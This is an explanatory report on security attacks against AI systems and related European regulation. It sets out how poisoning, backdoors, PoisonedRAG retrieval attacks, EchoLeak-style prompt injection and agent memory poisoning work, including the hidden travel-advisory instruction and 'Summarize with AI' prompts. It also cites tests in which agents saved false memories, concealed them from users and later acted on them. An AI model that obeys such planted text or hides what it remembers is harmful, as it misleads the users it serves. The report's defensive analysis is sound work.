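Attacks on AI systems target code as well as learned behaviour, but the two kinds of weakness differ in how engineers can repair them. Engineers can often fix a weakness in the software, hardware or network without changing what the model has learned. When the weakness comes from training, they can block particular routes to harm or retrain the model, but they usually can't remove the weakness without changing something else the model does.

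Spammers can fool both of the spam filters from the beginning, so evasion doesn't depend on learning, but the effects of a fix are easier to predict for the rule-based filter. If "w1nner" gets past that filter, an administrator can add the word to the list and know exactly which emails the new rule will block. If "meeting agenda" gets spam past the learned filter, the administrator can retrain it on more examples, but this may also change how it treats genuine emails about meetings. In a model with billions of weights, nobody can list all the side effects of retraining in advance.

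## How attackers, costs and defences differ between the surfaces

Attacks on AI also differ in who can carry them out, what they cost and how soon they work. A spammer can try new wordings on the learned spam filter from an ordinary email account and see the results within minutes. False spam reports take longer to work, because the filter first has to train on them. Changing one of the filter's weights on the mail server works immediately, but the spammer has to break into the server first.

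The table compares the eight cases, some of which are divided into separate attacks. "Laboratory" means that researchers attacked systems they had set up for the purpose, and "live product" means that they attacked a commercial product. "In the wild" means that the attackers weren't doing research.

| Attack | Access needed | Example of cost or effort | When it takes effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
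| Development: poisoned documents | Ability to publish on the web | 250 documents for gibberish; about 500,000 for the strongest command backdoor | After a developer trains on them | Laboratory |
| Development: backdoored model | An account on a model-sharing site | Less than $100 and about an hour | When someone uses the model | Laboratory |
| Development: LiteLLM packages | A stolen publishing credential | Unknown | When Python ran the malicious code | In the wild |
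| Runtime: bit flips | Permission to run a program on the GPU | About a minute; four days with error correction | Once a useful bit flips | Laboratory |
| Runtime: topic detection | A view of the encrypted traffic | 10,000 recorded answers on the topic | During the conversation | Live product |
| Runtime: theft of weights | Access to the stored weights | 11.6 days per terabyte at one megabyte per second | When the copy is complete | Calculation; one or two leaks in the wild |
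| Use: altered images | Ability to show the model an image | One query, if the image transfers from another model | Immediately | Live product: 2 of 30 combinations worked on cars |
| Use: EchoLeak | The victim's email address | One email | When the victim asks a related question | Live product |
| Use: copying the last layer | A paid account | $4 for ada; $12 for babbage | After the last query | Live product |
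| Use: distillation | Thousands of accounts | 28.8 million exchanges in 45 days | After the copier trains a model | In the wild, according to Anthropic |
| Use: recovering a book | An ordinary account | $119.97 for 95.8% of a novel | During the conversation | Live product |

Anyone can reach the use surface of a public service. Part of the development surface is almost as open, because an attacker can publish a web page that ends up in training data without having an account with the company that trains on it. The runtime surface is the hardest to reach, because the attacker needs a position on the network, a program on the right machine or a way into the servers.

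The costs are not directly comparable. They leave out the researchers' time and failed attempts, and the cheap backdoored model is useless to an attacker until somebody downloads it.

### Duration, detection and repair

An attacker who publishes poisoned documents can't control whether or when a developer trains on them. If the attack works, it can last as long as anyone uses the model, and usually only the developer can afford to retrain it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It requires them to document where their public training data came from, and recommends recording at least each page's address and when it was collected.

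The LiteLLM attack came to light within hours, but the stolen credentials stayed useful until their owners replaced them.

Sabotaged weights in GPU memory are easy to notice and last only until the operator reloads a clean copy, but nobody can take back stolen weights. Eavesdropping on encrypted traffic changes nothing on either machine, so neither the user nor the provider sees any sign of it.

ETSI recommends that operators make sure they can restore a system to a known good state. Restoring works well against bit flips, but it may be impossible after poisoning, because every saved version of the model may have been trained on the poisoned documents.

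An altered image affects one answer, but the attacker can resubmit it until the developer changes the model. Only Microsoft could fix the EchoLeak vulnerability, and it took about four months to do so after Aim reported it. Use-time attacks pass through the provider's systems, so the provider can log them, but hostile emails and distillation requests can look like ordinary use.

### What real attackers do

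When Apruzzese and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2022, they could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the same point about intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic. The citation adds no new evidence, but the 2026 paper gives good reasons why such attacks would be rare. Attackers can't see a working detector's gradients, outsiders can't normally query it, and attackers can change only some features of the traffic without breaking the connection between the others. Blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are much easier.

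These obstacles hardly affect attacks on language models. Anyone can practise on a public chatbot, and writing a hidden instruction requires no gradients. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing indirect prompt-injection tools to use against AI agents. This is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how often the tools work or how many victims there have been.

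The other real-world attacks also used simple methods: a stolen credential in the LiteLLM attack, altered logos for phishing, invented forum posts and, if Anthropic is right, huge numbers of accounts for distillation.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain these choices. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a success is worth g and each attempt costs c, then

expected profit per attempt = p × g − c

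Suppose a hidden instruction works in one email out of 1,000, each success is worth $50 and each email costs a tenth of a cent to send. The attacker earns a profit of about 4.9 cents per email, or $49,000 from a million emails, unless the provider notices and blocks them. A bit-flip attack that takes four days to prepare on one machine can't be repeated a million times, so it makes sense only against a valuable target. A spy who wants a particular company's weights may accept the four days of preparation, and would have no reason to disclose the attack.

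### Why incident counts mislead

Some collections of "real-world" attacks include cases in which nobody meant harm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Academics had carried out some of the attacks, occasionally against working products, and it was unclear who would want to do the same in real life. Other attacks would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted. Counting such cases as incidents makes attacks on AI look more common than they are.

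Undetected attacks have the opposite effect, and some kinds of attack are much harder to detect than others. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with malicious packages and 100 with poisoned training data. Victims notice 60 of the package attacks but only two of the poisonings, and they make half of each public. The public record would contain 30 package attacks and one poisoning, although the two were equally common.

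The same problem affects the evidence about phishers. Apruzzese and colleagues studied pages that a detector had classified with low confidence, so their sample would have excluded any page altered well enough to be misclassified with high confidence.

Money also affects what becomes public. Security companies can win customers with alarming reports, while victims may keep quiet to protect their reputation. AI developers can search their own logs for suspicious accounts, but no outsider can count how often a stranger's email has misled a company's private AI assistant. Incident records are therefore good evidence that a kind of attack happens, but not of how common it is compared with others.

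### Defences for each surface

During development, the defender has to control what goes into the model, which means knowing the source of the data, checking that files come from the right supplier and testing the result. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, and requires anyone who plans to use a released model to repeat its evaluations. Pretraining data remains the hardest part to control because a company can demand these measures from a supplier but not from the whole web.

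At runtime, defenders mostly need the same security that any valuable database needs, such as strong logins, encryption, timely software updates and separation between customers. A few measures are more specific to AI, such as padding streamed answers and limiting outgoing data to protect the weights.

Defenders can't keep attackers out of the use surface, because an attacker may be a customer or someone who emails a customer. They need a model that is hard to fool and a system that limits the damage when it is fooled. ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions it needs on other systems. It also requires companies that offer access to a model to protect it against attacks made through that access, for example by limiting the rate of queries.

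*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* argues that safeguards around the model are often a cheaper way to manage the risk than making the model robust. This is convincing for a phishing filter, where the company can add other checks, but less so for a car that has to read a stop sign, since there may be no time for another check.

### Guarantees and better odds

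A few defences guarantee something exact, provided that certain conditions hold.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Hash check | The file is the one the publisher hashed | The hash is genuine; the original may still be poisoned |
| Safetensors | Loading the weights can't run hidden commands | The loader has no bug, and the model needs no code of its own |
| Separate GPU for each customer | Other customers' programs can't flip bits in its memory | The customer's own programs are trustworthy |
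| Randomized smoothing | Small changes to an image don't change the answer | The change stays within the certified radius |
| Differential privacy | One record has little effect on the model | The record doesn't appear many times |
| CaMeL | The agent's actions follow the security policies | The policies cover every way to cause harm, and the software tracks data correctly |

Randomized smoothing also leaves a small chance of error. Every guarantee in the table is narrower than what the owner wants. For example, a company wants to know that a model is safe, but a hash shows only that the file hasn't changed.

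Most other defences only lower the attacker's chance of success. These include data filters, deduplication, error correction, adversarial training, training models to ignore injected instructions, injection detectors and account screening. An attack that works 8.5 per cent of the time needs about 12 attempts on average, while one that works 0.5 per cent of the time needs 200. The extra attempts may stop most attackers if each one risks discovery, but will only delay them if attempts are free and nobody is watching.

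Combining defences helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of injected emails, the model obeys 5 per cent of those it reads, and a final check misses 10 per cent of the harmful actions. If the failures are independent, the attack succeeds

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 per cent

of the time. But attackers choose their emails to get past every layer, as the EchoLeak team did, so the failures may not be independent.

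ETSI tells companies to recognise that AI systems will still have a higher level of risk after they have applied controls. *prEN 18282*, a draft AI security standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explicitly offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

### Who secures a hosted model

Many companies use a model that runs on its provider's servers. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the provider is then responsible for operating the model and the machines it runs on. The customer is still responsible for its own application, including the prompts, retrieved documents, user accounts, tool permissions, monitoring and what happens to the model's answers.

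A customer that runs someone else's model on its own machines also has to choose a trustworthy model, check its files, and isolate and update the servers. If the customer trains or adapts a model, it becomes responsible for the training data, the tests and the decision to release the result. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, it and the hosting company divide these duties. Since one product may use several models in different ways, the Exchange recommends recording who is responsible for each component.

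When a company builds a chatbot on a hosted model, the model's provider has to prevent bit flips, theft of the weights and poisoning of the pretraining data. The company has to keep malicious packages out of the chatbot's own software. Both have to defend against prompt injection. The provider can train the model to resist it, but the company decides whether the chatbot can read outside email and send messages.

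Some problems are not clearly the responsibility of either the provider or the customer. For example, a provider can pad its answers, but the padding disappears when the customer's server passes them on. Customers have less control over a finished product such as Copilot, as EchoLeak showed.

ETSI's standard divides duties among developers, the system operators who deploy and maintain the AI, and the data custodians who control the data. One company can have several of these roles. Developers have to tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators have to tell users. A developer that complies with the standard would therefore have to tell operators if it knows its model sometimes follows injected instructions. If a security update isn't possible, the developer needs another plan for reducing the risk.

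### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider" differently, to mean whoever puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the market, or into service, under its own name. A firm that sells a CV-screening tool built on another company's model is therefore a customer of the model's host but the tool's provider under the Act.

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as tools for recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in a medical device or lift. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider has to include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

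- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning tampering with pretrained components
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws

Prompt injection isn't on the list, although a hidden instruction could count as an input designed to make a model make a mistake. Stolen publishing credentials and bit flips presumably fall under the general duty to resist attackers who exploit vulnerabilities.

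Article 15 sets no numerical threshold for security. Security has to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a bank can't tell from the text whether it may use an agent that follows one in 200 injected instructions. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions. It notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly because of an attack or for natural reasons. Article 15 treats errors and faults in one paragraph and attackers in another, but the distinction can be hard to apply. For example, a car may miss a stop sign because an attacker put a sticker on it or because it is muddy.

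Companies have more time to comply than the original law gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to these dates:

| Kind of system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

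The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and the delay left the core requirements unchanged. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. But the new dates don't depend on the standards being ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so companies can't count on another extension.

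Systems already in use before these dates are largely exempt. If a private company starts using a CV-screening tool in November 2027, Article 15 will apply only if the tool's design changes significantly on or after 2 December. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models against cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

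### The European standards

If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company complies with the parts of the AI Act the standard covers. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, is about quality management rather than cybersecurity.

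prEN 18282 is meant to fill the gap for the security requirements in Article 15, but it is still a draft ("pr" marks a provisional standard). CEN and CENELEC submitted it for review on 7 May 2026, and DIN (2026), the German standards body, accepted comments until 15 July. A catalogue entry projects publication on 12 January 2027, less than 11 months before the first high-risk deadline. Even then, companies won't get the legal presumption until the Commission lists the standard.

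The draft is more detailed than the law. It sets out measures against each of the five problems in Article 15 and has a separate section on generative AI. Its definition of a confidentiality attack includes model extraction and membership inference, and it also defines indirect prompt injection and model files that run code when they load. Testers must consider how much an attacker knows about the model. If a technique isn't reasonably available, a provider can use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

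The draft leaves conventional computer security to other standards, so a company could follow it closely and still fall victim to an attack like the one on LiteLLM. As with ISO/IEC 27090, the OWASP AI Exchange contributed 70 pages to the draft, so the draft doesn't independently support the Exchange's categories.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive review, leaving reviewers' comments for the next edition. If prEN 18282 takes this route, companies will get it sooner, but any weaknesses the reviewers found could remain in the first edition.

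ETSI adopted its standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it or publish their own version. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes the standard's 13 principles, which run from the design of a system to its disposal. The standard covers staff training, suppliers and infrastructure as well as attacks on models, and it builds partly on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

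A company can use EN 304 223 now to organise its defences. But EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU law that the standard supports, so following it doesn't appear to give a company the presumption that it complies with Article 15.

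## Attacks that cross from one surface to another

An attack can start on one surface and do its damage on another. For example, an attacker can submit false spam reports through ordinary use to corrupt a spam filter's training. Such attacks take several steps, and blocking any necessary step stops the attack.

### Two attacks as chains

The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues built need one step in development and another in use:

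planted documents → training → trigger in a request → malicious command → ✕ → command runs

The best single defence is a check on commands, because it has to recognise only the malicious command. A filter on the training data would have to find most of about 500,000 planted documents.

Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. The file-path trigger is an exception because employees of the targeted company type it themselves, so a search for suspicious users would find only victims.

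A second chain starts at runtime:

break-in → ✕ → stolen weights → deceptive images made in private → one image submitted

The owner of a model can't see what a thief does with a stolen copy, so the defence has to come before the theft, for example as a limit on outgoing data. Retraining the model on the same data afterwards may not be enough, since images altered to fool one model often fool similar models too.

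MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists a 2020 case in which researchers at Berkeley did something similar without a break-in. They copied commercial translation services by collecting their translations, then used the copy to find inputs that also worked on the originals. These inputs made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words, produce vulgar text or drop sentences. A limit on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped the researchers, because they never touched the weights. The best point at which to stop this kind of attack therefore depends on how the attacker gets the copy.

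### From document to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation is harder to place on one surface, because text from outside becomes part of the running system. Its five stages are ingesting documents, splitting them into chunks, indexing the chunks, retrieving the relevant ones and generating an answer. During indexing, a small model converts each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. During retrieval, the software converts the user's question the same way and picks the chunks whose embeddings match best.

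A common way to score a match is to multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. Suppose a question has the embedding (1, 2) and a legitimate chunk has (1, 1). The chunk scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. A chunk that repeats the question might have the embedding (1, 2) and score 5, so the software would rank it higher.

In *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then gets a few texts into the document collection without being able to read the collection or query the language model. For the attack to work, the software must retrieve each text for the chosen question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it.

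The team therefore built each text from two parts. The first was a copy of the question, which made the text easy to retrieve. The second was a false passage of about 30 words, written by GPT-4. For a question about who runs OpenAI, the passage was a short news item saying that Tim Cook had joined the company as chief executive. On average, the team needed fewer than three attempts to get a passage that worked.

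In the main test, the collection held 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The team planted five texts for each of 100 questions, and the software retrieved five texts per question. The attack success rate is the share of questions for which the software's answer contained the attacker's false answer. The table compares the method with simpler ones, all using Google's PaLM 2. HotpotQA is a second set of questions, with its own collection of about 5.2 million texts.

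| What the attacker planted | Planted share of retrieved texts, main test | Success, main test | Success, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% | 6% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% | 100% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% | 93% |
| The question and a false passage | 96% | 97% | 99% |

The first row shows that getting a text retrieved isn't enough. But on HotpotQA, the false passage worked just as well without the question, so the two-part design isn't always necessary. Across eight language models and three collections, the attack succeeded 88 to 99 per cent of the time. Knowing how the retrieval software worked usually made little difference.

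These rates were measured under conditions that favour the attacker. The software retrieves five texts per question, so five planted texts can leave the model with no genuine text to compare them with. If it retrieved 20, at least 15 would be genuine, although Zou and colleagues report that the attack remained effective when they varied its settings. They also used short factual questions and models that are now several years old. A follow-up, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), allows only one planted text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks.

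### Poisoning, injection or neither

PoisonedRAG's texts don't fit the terms "poisoning" or "prompt injection" well. They leave the weights unchanged, unlike poisoned training data, and they contain no instructions, unlike a prompt injection. MITRE uses "RAG poisoning" for both false information and hidden instructions in retrieved documents, so EchoLeak would count as both RAG poisoning and prompt injection.

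A detector that looks for instructions will probably miss a false news item, just as Llama Prompt Guard 2 missed the false data in Choi's tests. Zou's team tried rewording questions and searching for improbable text, and found that neither was a sufficient defense.

Other defences work whatever the attack is called. A company can restrict who may add documents and record where each one came from. If it finds a malicious document, it can delete the document and its chunks from the index without retraining the model. For important questions, the software could also require independent sources to agree, though an attacker can publish several pages that appear independent.

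### A web page that becomes a memory

Some agents save notes about a user's preferences and past tasks, then load the relevant ones in later sessions. A false note can therefore outlast the conversation in which the agent saved it.

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, from the security company Forcepoint in 2026, illustrates this with an imaginary travel assistant. An attacker publishes a travel advisory that contains, near the bottom, a hidden request to remember for future travel tasks that "ABC Travel Support" is the official emergency booking provider. When the assistant visits the page, a separate program extracts all the text, visible or not, and passes it to the model. The assistant saves the claim as a useful fact. A month later, the user asks for help with a cancelled flight, and the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

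Forcepoint's code is a simplified simulation with no language model. It uses fixed text patterns to decide what to remember, so it illustrates the attack but doesn't show that it would work on a real agent. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports the demonstration without mentioning this limitation.

The simulation also includes a defence in which the agent scores each memory before using it, adding 25 points for each of five warning signs: a claim of authority such as "official", a word such as "provider" or "support", a web address, urgency, and no confirmation from the user. It rejects any memory that scores 50 or more. The planted claim scores 100. But "for cancelled flights, ring 555 0100" would score 25 and be accepted, while a harmless unconfirmed note naming the user's internet provider would score 50 and be rejected. Faizan also proposes checking the source's reputation and looking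 for conflicts with existing memories, which might catch the phone number.

Tests on real agents provide better evidence. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrates memory poisoning on an Amazon Bedrock agent. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that use a single email. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, didn't tell the user and later acted on it. Attacks succeeded in 49 of 56 cases against the agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against Anthropic's Claude Code SDK running Sonnet 4.6.

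Companies have already tried the technique for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. Many websites had put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts worked. Training a model to rank instructions by source may not help here, because the text arrives as the user's own message.

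Memory poisoning of this kind combines injection and poisoning. Text hidden in a page gets the agent to save false information, which later misleads it. A defence that guards only against injection has to work when the agent first reads the page, because the saved memory may contain only what looks like a plain statement of fact, with no suspicious instruction to detect.

Defenders therefore also need controls on the memory. MITRE recommends recording the source of every update, keeping known-good earlier versions, and restoring one if something looks wrong. In the travel case, if the memory had recorded that the "official" provider came from an unknown website, the agent could have asked the user before relying on it.

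### Conversations as training data

A developer that trains on users' conversations turns the use surface into a route to the weights:

planted conversations → stored logs → ✕ → training → changed behaviour for everyone

Chat logs should be checked before they are used as training data. A filter on the live chatbot may miss the attack, because each conversation can look harmless and the attacker doesn't need an immediate effect.

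If a developer trains on one conversation in every 1,000, an attacker who wants to plant 250 conversations in the training data would need to have about 250,000 conversations with the model. That is a lot for one person, but in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign that averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. The figure of 250 comes from the gibberish experiment and may not apply to conversations. The attacker also writes only one side of each conversation and has to get the model to supply the other.

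MITRE records a possible attack of this kind on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one type of ransomware. Somebody had used a program to make many variants of a single file, and the service classified them as the same type even though some wouldn't run. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown. The uploads show how outsiders can fill a shared source of data, but they don't prove that any detector learned to misclassify files as a result.

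MITRE advises developers to clean data before training, and to keep doing so if the model continues to learn. Limiting how many conversations each account can contribute would also help, although an attacker with thousands of accounts could get around the limit. Keeping an earlier version of the model lets developers undo a bad update.

Training on conversations can also expose them. If the model memorises a confidential document that one user pasted in, another user may be able to extract it.

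### Three ways to classify the memory attack

The travel-assistant attack looks different under each of the main classifications.

| Classification | The travel-assistant attack |
|---|---|
| Three surfaces | Use-time attack, with effects that stay in the running system |
| NIST | Deployment stage; integrity violation; control of a web page the agent reads; little or no knowledge of the model |
| MITRE ATLAS | Prepare the page → gain access when the agent visits → inject the instruction → persist in memory → cause harm |

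Dividing attacks by surface helps a company assign work. The team that handles web content needs to filter the page, and the team that runs the agent needs to protect its memory. But calling this a use-time attack could lead the company to check the inputs without checking the stored notes.

NIST's scheme is better for comparing experiments. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with grey-box attackers in between. A success rate means little without this information. PoisonedRAG's 97 per cent success rate is more worrying because the attacker couldn't see or query the retrieval software, while BridgeHammer's 88.9 per cent required extensive access to the victim's computer. The scheme also classifies attacks by goal, so a false memory that makes an agent leak conversations would be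 a privacy violation instead. It is less useful for describing the order of events, such as the month between the visit and the bad advice.

ATLAS is most useful for investigating an incident or planning defences, because it follows an attack step by step. An investigator who finds a false memory can trace it back to the page it came from, then check whether other agents visited that page. ATLAS also rates the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

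The July 2026 version still rates memory poisoning as "Demonstrated", five months after Microsoft reported attempts by 31 companies. Microsoft describes those companies as legitimate businesses rather than threat actors, which may explain the rating, but biased advice is the same problem for users whoever causes it.
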